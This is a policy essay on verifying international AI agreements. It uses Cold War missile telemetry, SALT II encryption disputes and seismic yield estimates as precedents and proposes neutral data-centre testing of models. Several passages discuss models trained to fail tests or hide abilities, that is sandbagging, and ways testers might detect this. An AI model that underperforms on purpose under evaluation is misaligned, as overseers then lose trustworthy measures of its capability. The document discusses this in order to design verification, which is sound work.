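Running the same sealed test on open-weight models also lets A check the test without B revealing any questions, because A can measure those models itself. If B's test rates a weak model as dangerous at hacking, A has evidence that the test is too easy.

Even with these measures, A could call a fair task unfair. But this matters only when B accuses A, because A has no reason to challenge a test that clears it. An accusation rests on tasks that A's model completed, and A can reproduce those successes by running the model on the tasks B reveals. B would have to reveal more tasks to convince other states than to satisfy itself, and if those tasks contain unreported flaws, B may prefer to keep quiet about a violation.

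## How Soviet weapons were measured from outside, and the SALT II telemetry dispute

During the Cold War, American intelligence agencies had to work out what Soviet weapons could do. This was B's problem, but with no access at all. Historians can now check many of the agencies' estimates, because the CIA has declassified its forecasts and researchers have read Soviet documents. The agencies learned to count Soviet weapons fairly well, but found it much harder to tell how well the weapons worked.

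### The bomber gap and the missile gap

Between 1955 and 1957, US intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have 700 to 800 heavy bombers, and Americans became alarmed about a "bomber gap". The Soviet Union never had more than 150, plus 50 that served as tankers, according to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. Analysts had known little about Soviet aircraft production and had guessed at what the Soviet armed forces would want. By 1958 the CIA had corrected the forecast, partly by studying U-2 spy plane photographs of aircraft factories.

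In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. Two months later it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. By December the agencies thought it might have 500 ICBMs by mid-1961. Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history, compare a forecast from February 1960 with the number of launchers that the agencies later established:

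| Date | Actual launchers | Air Force forecast | Agencies' joint forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact. Most of their other evidence came from test flights. In November 1958 a panel of missile experts expected 20 to 30 more Soviet tests by the following July. When the panel met again in August, it had seen only 15 and concluded that Moscow was not running a crash programme. Because the tests continued, it still expected Moscow to deploy the missile being tested, the SS-6. But the SS-6 was too cumbersome for war. Its fuel had to stay extremely cold and could not remain in the missile for long, so Soviet leaders built a handful of launchers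 and waited for a better design.

Analysts drew opposite conclusions from the same evidence. When Soviet missile tests paused in 1958–59, the Air Force thought that the missile worked and that deployment had begun. The CIA, Army and Navy suspected technical trouble, and Garthoff reports that they were right. Nobody could find the missile bases. CIA analysts calculated that deploying 500 missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers and leave obvious traces. The Air Force correctly answered that the agencies had not looked everywhere, since the U-2 had photographed only part of the country. Parkinson and Potter note that the services' dissents matched their short-term interests. The Air Force, which ran most of America's long-range missiles and bombers, gave the highest forecasts.

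The Soviet Union ended the U-2 flights by shooting one down in May 1960, but that August an American satellite returned its first usable photographs. In 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the United States and Britain, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax. By September the agencies had good coverage of more than half of the areas where bases were most likely, and analysts could recognise a base because it resembled the launch sites at the test range. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) lowered the estimate of the current Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers. It forecast 75 to 125 for mid-1963, when the actual number was 91. The Air Force dissented again and forecast 250.

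### What missile telemetry reveals

A photograph of a silo shows where a missile is, but not how much it can carry or how accurate it is. American analysts got much of that information from telemetry, the performance data that a missile radios to its makers during a test flight. This data includes acceleration, fuel flow, engine pressure and guidance corrections. Anyone with a suitable antenna in the right place can record the signal.

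One quantity that analysts wanted was throw-weight. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), known as SALT II, defines this as the combined weight of a missile's warheads, the devices that release and aim them, and the decoys and other aids that help them get past defences. Two formulas connect it to telemetry:

thrust = fuel flow × exhaust speed

mass = thrust / acceleration

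Suppose a missile's last stage burns 100 kg of fuel a second and expels the exhaust at 3,000 metres per second. The thrust is 300,000 newtons. If the missile's accelerometer reads 60 metres per second squared just before the engine stops, the missile's remaining mass is 5,000 kg. Subtracting 1,500 kg for the empty stage leaves a throw-weight of 3,500 kg.

Radar can track the missile and measure its acceleration, but not its thrust. An engine with 240,000 newtons of thrust pushing 4,000 kg would produce the same track, but the throw-weight would be only 2,500 kg. An analyst who lost the fuel-flow data would therefore have trouble telling the two missiles apart.

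Telemetry also helped analysts count warheads. Many missiles of the 1970s carried several warheads, and a small steerable vehicle released them one at a time towards different targets. The vehicle gets lighter with each release, so the same thrust accelerates it more. If a 3,000 kg vehicle drops a 300 kg warhead, its acceleration rises by 11%.

Accuracy was harder to measure, because analysts did not know exactly where Soviet engineers had aimed. They could calculate how far a warhead would miss by comparing the guidance system's readings of the missile's motion with the radar track. They then had to allow for errors they could not observe, and often relied on American experience. An early *National Intelligence Estimate* on Soviet ICBMs acknowledged placing "considerable reliance" on the general state of the art and "US analogy". It calculated a typical miss of about 2 nautical miles (3.7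 km) in theory, but expected about 3 (5.6 km) in practice.

### Why accuracy mattered

The usual measure of accuracy is the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the aim point within which half of the warheads land. If warheads scatter in the same bell-shaped pattern in every direction, the chance that one lands farther away than a distance *r* is 0.5<sup>(*r*/CEP)²</sup>. This is 50% when *r* equals the CEP, as the definition requires. Let LR be the lethal radius, the distance within which an explosion destroys a missile silo. The chance that one warhead destroys its target is then

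*P*(kill) = 1 − 0.5<sup>(LR/CEP)²</sup>

A Soviet SS-19 warhead had a lethal radius of about 300 m against an American silo. It would destroy the silo 63% of the time with a CEP of 250 m, but only 32% of the time with a CEP of 400 m. Because the lethal radius grows with the cube root of the yield, halving the CEP raises the chance of a kill as much as making the warhead eight times as powerful.

Planners usually assumed that the attacker would aim two warheads at each silo. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008), a study based on Soviet archives, assumes that 85% of Soviet missiles would work. With a CEP of 250 m, two independent warheads would have a 79% chance of destroying a silo, and about 210 of America's 1,000 Minuteman missiles would survive. With a CEP of 400 m, about 530 would survive.

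This difference was central to an American debate about a "window of vulnerability", a period in the early 1980s when a Soviet first strike might destroy most American land-based missiles. In 1981 the agencies estimated that a well-executed attack could destroy 75–80% of the silos. The United States could still have retaliated with bombers and submarines, and Podvig doubts that the Soviet Union could have gained anything from such an attack.

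### Team B and the SS-19

In 1976 the CIA let outside experts, known as Team B, review the same intelligence its own analysts used. Many of these experts believed the CIA was underestimating the Soviet threat. They concluded that Soviet missiles were more accurate than the agencies thought and that Moscow wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war. The agencies at first resisted these conclusions but later raised their estimates of Soviet missile accuracy.

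In October 1977 the Soviet Union began testing improved versions of three missiles, including the SS-18 and SS-19. American analysts apparently took them for a new generation that they had not expected until the early 1980s, and credited them with the accuracy they had predicted for that generation. Podvig compared the American figures with documents kept by Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry to the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee. The last column of this table applies the formula with a lethal radius of 300 m:

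| Missiles | Source of the figure | CEP (m) | Chance that one warhead destroys a silo |
|---|---|---|---|
| First versions, deployed from 1974 | US estimate before Team B | 470 | 25% |
| First versions | US estimates after Team B | 400 | 32% |
| First versions | Soviet documents | 650–700 | 12–14% |
| Improved versions, tested from 1977 | US estimates | 220–280 | 55–72% |
| Improved versions | Soviet documents | 350–430 | 29–40% |

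The Soviet documents give a missile's "maximum error", which is about 2.3 times the CEP, so Podvig divided their figures by 2.3. The missiles in the tests flew only about 6,300 km, while a wartime flight would have been 8,000 to 9,000 km. Guidance errors usually grow with distance, so the missiles would probably have been less accurate in a war.

The Arms Control Association's *The 1970s ICBM 'Window of Vulnerability' Still Lingers* blames Team B for skewing the CIA's later estimates. The table suggests Team B was only partly responsible. The agencies had overestimated Soviet accuracy before Team B met, and Podvig thinks the change from 470 to 400 m would have mattered little if analysts had not also misread the 1977 tests.

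In 1985 the CIA raised its estimate of the SS-19's CEP by "better than a third", to about 400 m, according to Gordon's *CIA Downgrades Estimate of Soviet SS-19*. An official told Gordon that at that accuracy even two warheads would give low confidence of destroying a silo. Accounts differ on how large the revision was. The New York Times' *U.S. Study Finds a Soviet ICBM Is Less of a Threat* (1985) gives the earlier figure as 1,000 feet, or about 300 m, while a historian cited by Podvig gives about 220 m. All three accounts put the new figure close to 400 m, and the Soviet documents support it.

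The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency disagreed with the CIA, although both relied on much the same observations of Soviet tests. Both agencies still considered the SS-18 accurate enough to threaten silos. The Soviet documents give its CEP as 370 m, hardly better than the SS-19's, so the CIA had corrected only part of its mistake.

The old estimate had already affected negotiations. The New York Times reported that after 1977, President Carter's negotiators accepted an overall limit on the number of multiple-warhead missiles and set aside their efforts to limit destructive power. The estimate was corrected eight years later.

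### The dispute over encryption

Verification of SALT II relied on "national technical means", the satellites, radars and listening posts that each state operates itself. In Article XV, both sides promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means and not to use deliberate concealment to impede verification. The Soviet Union had begun to encrypt part of its telemetry in the mid-1970s, and American negotiators objected when it encrypted data from SS-18 tests in 1978.

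In early 1979, the United States lost two listening posts in northern Iran because of the Iranian revolution. The posts had recorded signals from Soviet missiles soon after launch, so that spring critics of SALT II could ask how the United States would verify the treaty. American equipment in western China, operated under a secret agreement with Beijing to share the data, later made up for part of the loss.

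The negotiators responded with the Second Common Understanding to Article XV, which let each side transmit telemetry however it liked, including in encrypted form, but barred it from deliberately denying telemetry to the other "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty". The negotiators did not list which measurements this covered.

Moscow could therefore argue that it was free to encrypt anything the United States did not need, and it asked Washington to specify which data it needed. Washington refused, because a list would have shown which signals the United States could intercept and how it used them. It argued that the Soviet Union already knew which data mattered. Some data clearly did matter, because SALT II allowed each side only one new type of light ICBM and counted a missile as new if its throw-weight or certain other features differed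 from an existing missile's by more than 5%. For a missile with a throw-weight of 1,000 kg, that is 50 kg, a difference analysts would struggle to detect without fuel-flow data.

SALT II did not limit missile accuracy, so the Soviet Union had a good argument that it could encrypt data that showed only how well its guidance systems worked. The treaty gave the United States no right to the accuracy data it needed to judge the threat to its silos, which was its greatest worry.

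In January 1980, soon after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on SALT II, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. The United States never ratified the treaty, but both governments said they would observe its limits. In January 1984 President Reagan told Congress that the Soviet Union was violating this commitment by encrypting telemetry from new missiles. His administration also accused it of testing a second new type, the SS-25. Moscow replied that the SS-25 was a modernised version of the older SS-13. The dispute was partly about the two missiles' throw-weight, one of the quantities that encryption could hide.

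Reagan abandoned the SALT II limits in 1986, citing the encryption, the SS-25 and excess Soviet missiles and bombers, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Gordon (1986), in *C.I.A., Evaluating Soviet Threat, Often Is Not So Grim as Pentagon*, reported that the CIA estimated the Soviet Union could have about 16,000 warheads by the mid-1990s under the limits and 21,000 without them. The United States therefore gave up limits that the CIA thought were restraining the Soviet Union, partly because it could not get all the data it wanted to check compliance.

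### From START I to New START

The next treaty, START I, signed in 1991, removed the ambiguity. With narrow exceptions, each side had to broadcast all the measurements its missiles made during test flights. It could not encrypt or jam the signal, or store the data in a capsule for later recovery instead of broadcasting it. After each flight, it had to give the other side tapes of the telemetry and the information needed to interpret them.

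START I limited the total throw-weight of each side's missiles and assigned a number of warheads to each missile type, so both sides needed telemetry to check compliance. Each side had some protection against false telemetry tapes because it could compare them with any part of the broadcast it had intercepted, and compare the acceleration on the tapes with its own radar track.

START I expired in December 2009. Its successor, New START, took effect in February 2011 and did not limit throw-weight. Inspectors could count the warheads on selected missiles, so telemetry was no longer essential for verification. The two sides exchanged telemetry from an equal number of launches, up to five a year, and each chose which of its own flights to share. New START also dropped START I's general ban on encrypting telemetry.

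Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, and the United States stopped providing telemetry that June. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The telemetry exchange had lasted through several changes of government in both countries, but it required both to take part.

### Measuring explosions from a distance

Nuclear tests raised a similar problem of interpretation. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test weapons underground with a yield above 150 kilotons. An explosion sends seismic waves through the Earth, and seismologists can estimate its yield *Y*, in kilotons, from the magnitude *m* that distant stations record. For hard rock at the American test site in Nevada, a widely used formula was

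*m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log<sub>10</sub> *Y*

For the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, seismologists later settled on approximately

*m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log<sub>10</sub> *Y*

The rock far below Nevada is relatively hot and absorbs much of the energy in seismic waves. Semipalatinsk lies on older, colder rock that transmits the waves better, so the same explosion registers as a larger one. A 150-kiloton test there would have a magnitude of about 6.08. An analyst who put that into the Nevada formula would get about 470 kilotons, about three times the true yield. Even a legal 50-kiloton test would look like 170 kilotons, leading the analyst to report a violation.

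The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probably breaking the limit. Expert panels advising the Pentagon wanted a larger correction for geology, but Richard Perle, an assistant defence secretary, opposed it because he thought seismic readings were a poor basis for judging Soviet tests. The CIA adopted the change anyway in January 1986, which lowered its estimates by about 20%, according to Gordon's 1986 article. Some Soviet tests still seemed to exceed the limit, but by no more than the margin of error. The reduction was much smaller than the threefold error, probably because the official method had already corrected for some of the difference.

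Without a Soviet explosion of known yield, nobody could be sure how large to make the correction. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each state let the other's scientists measure a nuclear test at its own site, in Nevada in August and at Semipalatinsk in September. The American team lowered a cable into a hole near the explosive. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the team calculated the yield from the speed of the crushing, without relying on distant seismometers.

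Seismologists could then compare that yield with the magnitude that stations around the world had recorded. If the slope of the formula is *b*, one explosion with known yield *Y*<sub>0</sub> and magnitude *m*<sub>0</sub> fixes the other coefficient:

*a* = *m*<sub>0</sub> − *b* log<sub>10</sub> *Y*<sub>0</sub>

One test cannot check the slope, but it removes most of the error if the rest of the site has similar rock. In 1990 the two states agreed on new rules that allowed on-site measurements of larger tests, and the treaty came into force 16 years after they signed it.

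### What carries over to AI models

Soviet engineers had to fly a missile thousands of kilometres many times before they could rely on it, and they could not hide those flights from American radar. But A's engineers can test a model thousands of times inside a data centre without sending any signal B could intercept.

This weakens the closest equivalent to exchanging telemetry, in which A would hand over the records of its own capability tests. The Americans could check a Soviet tape against their own observations of the same flight, but B could not observe A's test independently, so it would have to rely on signed records from the computers or rerun a sample of the work.

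Estimating AI capabilities raises almost the same calibration problem. When B predicts A's capability from training compute, it uses a formula fitted mostly to its own companies' models, but A's training methods may differ from theirs, as Kazakh rock differs from Nevada's. A verified compute figure and a reliable test score for one of A's models would give B a reference point, as the 1988 experiment did. This correction would go out of date sooner, however, because A can change its training methods within months, while the rock at a test site stays the same.

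SALT II's wording could also cause problems in an AI agreement. If A and B agree only that A will not withhold records in a way that "impedes verification", A can ask B which records it needs, and B's answer could reveal how it detects sandbagging. START I avoided this argument by requiring each side to share nearly everything its missiles broadcast. An AI agreement could likewise require complete test records, though A would object that they reveal much more about its model than telemetry revealed about a missile.

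A and B could also borrow SALT II's rules for counting weapons. The treaty treated every missile of a type as carrying multiple independently aimed warheads if that type had been flight-tested with them. It counted all the launchers around two Soviet bases, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, as multiple-warhead launchers, although some held older missiles. For cruise missiles, it defined range as the distance a missile could fly before running out of fuel, not the distance it had flown in a test. An AI agreement could count a model as over the limit once any version of it had exceeded the limit in any test, so B would not have to show what each copy can do.

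Such rules worked for missiles because a state needed time, factories and more test flights to turn one type into another, whereas A's cyber service could secretly fine-tune a copy of a permitted model. Models also go out of date much faster than missiles. When the CIA corrected its 1977 estimate of the SS-19 in 1985, the missile was still in service, so the correction was useful. Moonshot replaced Kimi K3 with a much stronger model after about three months.

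## Proposals for neutral testing of both sides' models

American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear explosions in 1988, after years of argument about what distant seismometers had recorded. The United States and China have not done anything comparable with AI models. As of early December 2026, neither government appears to have announced a joint test, an exchange of testers or a neutral test site. The two governments have agreed to keep talking about AI, and researchers have worked out some of what a neutral test would require.

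### What the two governments have agreed

*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported on 24 September that the two governments had just held their first AI dialogue, although their officials had also met about AI in Geneva in May 2024. Days later, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, both sides announced that they would continue the talks and set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both announcements, and neither quoted passage mentions testing. The White House promised another round by November. It calls the talks the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using President Trump's preferred name for AI, while Beijing calls them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

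In November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told the National Committee on US-China Relations that Washington expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's report, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Under such an exchange, each side would tell the other how it tests its own models, but would not have to let the other test them.

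Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account promises more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump said at the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

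China would prefer a wider forum. Asked in September whether talks with Washington were a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, a foreign ministry spokesperson said that the United Nations should be the main channel and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Trump and Xi are expected to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

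### Who proposes what

The most detailed proposal is in *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, a group led by researchers at Oxford. Under their scheme, states would install simple, purpose-built verification devices in ordinary data centres and create a "mutually verified" data centre that could run computations without exposing either side's secrets.

Harack and colleagues make deliberately pessimistic assumptions: a state can spread training over many small sites, algorithms improve quickly, and a treaty may have to cover secret military and intelligence work. Even so, they judge that states could verify rules about computing in data centres after five years of serious effort, though not today. They expect verification of AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even then.

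The UN Scientific Advisory Board also suggests neutral data centres, which the parties would build and guard together. It is less confident about building verification into AI hardware, for which experts' estimates range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

MIRI proposes running the test in a trusted execution environment, using only code that both sides had approved. It adds that AI systems might carry out evaluations without leaking sensitive data. An AI tester could adjust its prompts to the model's answers, as a human expert would, and the two states could erase it afterward. Before the test, they would have to agree that the tester was competent and that neither of them had tampered with it.

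These proposals are not independent of one another. Aaron Scher of MIRI is one of Harack's co-authors, and he, Harack and Trager all took part in the expert discussion behind the UN brief. None of the institutions that Harack and colleagues list is Chinese, and Beijing might define a neutral data centre differently.

Other proposals start from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses which of 24 IAEA tools would work for AI, without taking a side on whether AI needs such an agency. Roughly once a year, the IAEA reviews each state by comparing the state's own reports with inspectors' findings and other information, such as news, scientific papers and reports from other states. This method tries to reach a conclusion about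 the whole state, which is also what B wants to know about A, whereas a test in a neutral data centre can clear one model.

The IAEA is a weaker precedent for the United States and China, the two states that matter most here. Both are recognised nuclear-weapon states, so they choose which civilian facilities to offer for inspection, and the agency does not check their arsenals. When the IAEA finds that a state has broken its obligations, its board can report the state to the UN Security Council, where both countries have a veto.

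National testing agencies could also cooperate directly. In November 2024 the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and other governments, but not China, set up an international network of AI safety institutes. Three of the institutes tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B as a first joint exercise.

China has founded its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that 29 countries signed the agreement creating it in Shanghai in July 2026. Although UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, the Chinese magazine Caixin described WAICO as an attempt to shape governance outside the UN system, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Anadolu's *What to expect from China's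 global AI conference* lists WAICO's three main goals as cooperation on innovation, inclusive development and joint governance, none of which mentions testing. WAICO could add testing later, but Washington would probably not accept a tester that China had founded and hosted, just as Beijing would probably not accept CAISI.

The designs answer the practical questions differently. The IAEA and OPCW (Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons) columns follow what those bodies do now, and the first column is one way to complete the data-centre idea:

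| | Joint data centre | Agency like the IAEA | Network of national institutes | Laboratories like the OPCW's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | A third country | Headquarters in a third country, with visits to each state | Each institute, at home | Laboratories in many countries |
| Staff | Experts from both states | International inspectors | National testers | National scientists whom the OPCW has approved |
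| Author of the tests | Both states | The agency | The institutes together | The OPCW sets the rules and the laboratories apply them |
| What enters | Weights and secret tasks | Declarations and inspectors' findings | Public weights, or whatever developers share | Samples |
| Result | A short verdict, to both states | A yearly conclusion about each state | A published report | Findings, to member states |
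| After a failure | Retest, then talks between the two states | The agency's board, then the Security Council | No formal step | A vote of the members |

### One model in a joint data centre

Suppose A and B build a centre in a third country to check that their models stay within an agreed limit on hacking ability. Either side might have tampered with the chips, so they buy 120 of Nvidia's H200s, take apart 60 chosen at random and install the rest. If someone had altered five of the 120, the chance of missing all five would be about 3%. The remaining 60 have about 8.5 terabytes of memory, enough to run a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro without compressing it. At $30,000 a chip, the inspection would destroy $1.8 million of hardware.

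Both sides then run an open-weight model that each has already tested at home. If the centre's score differs from their own by more than chance would explain, they stop and look for the cause.

A sends B a hash of the model's weights in advance, and A's staff then bring the weights on encrypted drives. B's staff bring 300 hacking tasks and the solutions they need for fine-tuning, which they would not risk loading onto A's own computers. Each side needs to write the tasks for the other's model, because if A wrote the tasks for its own model, it could train the model to fail them. B might make its tasks too easy in order to accuse A, so the open-weight model, which everyone knows to be weak, attempts them too. If it scores above 50%, the tasks are too easy.

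At 20,000 tokens a second, the centre would need nearly nine days to process the 15 billion tokens that 300 long attempts can use, not counting fine-tuning. The machines would output only whether the score reached 50%, how often the model refused and how often it ran out of tokens. Both states would receive these results at the same time, then watch each other destroy the drives and erase the chips' memory.

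Chance alone would cause some false accusations. A model that can exploit 47% of all such flaws would still score 50% or more on about one in six random sets of 300 tasks. The treaty could allow a second test with new tasks and count only two failures as a violation, which would cut that model's risk of a false accusation to under 3%. But the second test would also raise, from 14% to 25%, the chance that a model able to exploit 53% of the flaws would pass.

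So far, B has measured only the model that A brought. To check whether A uses the same model, the devices in the other half of the Oxford scheme could record samples of the work in A's data centres, and the joint centre could rerun them.

After a second failure, A might have to stop using the model, retrain it and submit it again. The centre could not compel A, but if A refused, B could publish the result, restrict trade or leave the agreement.

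### How chemical weapons inspectors use laboratories

The OPCW has faced several of these problems since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. The United States and China are both members. The organisation has approved about 30 "designated laboratories" to analyse samples off-site, including some in those two countries.

When inspectors take a sample under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected state can keep a portion or take a duplicate, so it can run its own analysis if it disputes the result. At least two designated laboratories must analyze any sample sent off-site. On site, inspectors can run their instruments in a "blinded" mode that reports only chemicals relevant to the convention, which protects a company's other secrets.

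The laboratories earn their status through regular proficiency tests. The OPCW sends them samples without telling them the contents, and they have 15 days to report what they find. To qualify, a laboratory needs the top mark in at least two of three consecutive tests and no less than the next-best mark in the third. A laboratory fails a test if it reports a chemical that the organisers did not include. Designated laboratories must keep taking the tests and can lose their status.

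A body for AI could test its testers in the same way. It could give them ten models, five of which had learned to hide an ability, and require nine correct verdicts, which someone guessing would manage about 1% of the time. Even a team that judged each model correctly 90% of the time would pass only 74% of single rounds and 40% of three-round series. The testers in UK AISI's auditing game, who got only two models out of five right, would have failed. Such tests could help even if A and B never agreed on a neutral site, because each would learn how far to trust the other's testers.

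Known samples also protect the laboratories from accusations. After the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, designated laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent. Russia's foreign minister then claimed that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of a different chemical, BZ. The OPCW explained that its laboratory had put a precursor of BZ into a control sample to check the Swiss laboratory's work. Russia still rejected Britain's account of the attack, and identifying the substance did not by itself establish who had used it.

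Split-sample testing is hard to apply to AI. A foreign government could do little with a few milligrams of a nerve agent sent to its laboratory, but a copy of the weights would give it the whole model. Sending copies to two laboratories would double the opportunities for theft. It would be better to have two teams work in the same sealed building with separate sets of tasks. If their scores differed by more than chance would explain, A could ask for a third team before anyone drew a conclusion.

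The OPCW can respond to violations, though slowly. Its members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, several years after investigators first attributed chemical attacks to the Syrian government. Losing voting rights would probably have little effect on the United States or China.

### Objections

Developers would object that a rival might steal the weights. If each test released 1,000 bits, leaking 5.6 terabytes of weights through the results would take about 45 billion tests. But a person could still smuggle the weights out on a pocket-sized storage drive. Guards from both states would have to search everyone who left, and A would have to keep control of the decryption key until the run began. American companies would take the greater risk, since several Chinese companies already publish their weights.

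The UN board warns that it may be hard to identify a third party that everyone trusts. A joint centre reduces this problem because each state can check the building, chips and code for itself. But either state can close the centre by withdrawing its staff, as Russia and the United States ended their exchange of missile telemetry.

At nine days per test, a neutral centre could complete about 40 tests a year. Nine Chinese companies alone have released roughly 150 models a year since 2021, so the centre would need a rule for choosing which models to test, such as a compute threshold. Tests also go out of date, so a pass would need an expiry date. A yearly certificate for Kimi K3 would still have been in force when K3.1 Pro replaced it.

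Hidden models are harder to deal with because a neutral site can test only what the two states bring to it. Krawec suggests collecting public evidence, as the IAEA does. The agency's open-source system gathers relevant news, papers and social media posts twice a day, and analysts spend five minutes to an hour a day checking the results. Krawec rates the idea as highly feasible because independent researchers could build a similar database for AI without any government's permission. Such a database would have recorded OpenAI's announcement of its unreleased mathematical model, but would probably miss a small military project whose staff kept it secret.

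The IAEA also requires states to list the nuclear material at each facility. Krawec's equivalent is a confidential inventory of the hardware in every data centre. She rates its feasibility as low because no central body has the power to demand it. Even when a treaty grants such powers, its members may not use them. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request a surprise "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory, but none ever has.

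The most immediate obstacle to neutral testing is that neither government has asked for it. VOA reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most that relations can support. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that American companies can slow down by no more than their lead over China. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian replies that the demand for a larger lead could become a permanent argument against slowing down.

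If she is right, a neutral test would not calm Washington by itself. But a test that included internal models would reduce uncertainty about the true lead, and might let officials measure Amodei's condition. It might also show that the lead was smaller than they hoped and strengthen the case for racing.

Political conditions can change faster than engineers can build verification technology. The Reagan administration accused Moscow of breaking the nuclear test limit but later ran the joint experiment with the Soviets. Harack and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles as a case where better verification had given negotiators more options. They therefore want states to invest in the technology before they need it.

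The hardware firm Amodo is building a pilot system that reruns AI computations on a rack of H200s, and the start-up Lucid Computing is testing verification devices against a government-funded team that tries to defeat them. These descriptions come from the companies themselves, in Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Neither project involves a Chinese partner.

### Smaller steps

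The exchange of testing practices that Bessent described could begin with a common format for reporting results. Each side could state the tools, token budget, number of attempts and margin of error behind every score without revealing any tasks. A shared format would have shown immediately that much of the disagreement over DeepSeek V4 Pro came from the choice of benchmarks.

A and B could then test the same open-weight model separately and exchange scores. The model's latent capability *L* is the same for both testers if they agree on a budget, so it cancels when they compare results:

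*E*<sub>A</sub> − *E*<sub>B</sub> = (*L* − *G*<sub>A</sub>) − (*L* − *G*<sub>B</sub>) = *G*<sub>B</sub> − *G*<sub>A</sub>

If A's testers get 60% from a model and B's testers get 52% from the same model, B's testers are missing at least 8 points. This error distorts B's estimate of its lead when it compares its own model with A's. The exercise would not require any new access. Each side might hold back its best methods, because a high score would show the other how well it can bring out a model's abilities. Even so, both would learn whether they could agree on the easier part of the problem.

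The incident channel could supply some of the staff. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on when to notify each other and would probably need dedicated technical staff. In the United States, six companies that signed a White House accord agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Those auditors will work only on American models, but Beijing could examine and criticise their procedures.

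A third country could host a rehearsal with models that are already public, so that a failure would expose nothing. Singapore is a plausible candidate because its AI Safety Institute has taken part in a sealed test of a Google model. However, a Chinese developer that ran its best model on American chips in Singapore might need permission from both the United States and China under their export rules. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the United States took steps in November to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. China has drafted limits on the overseas use of its leading models.
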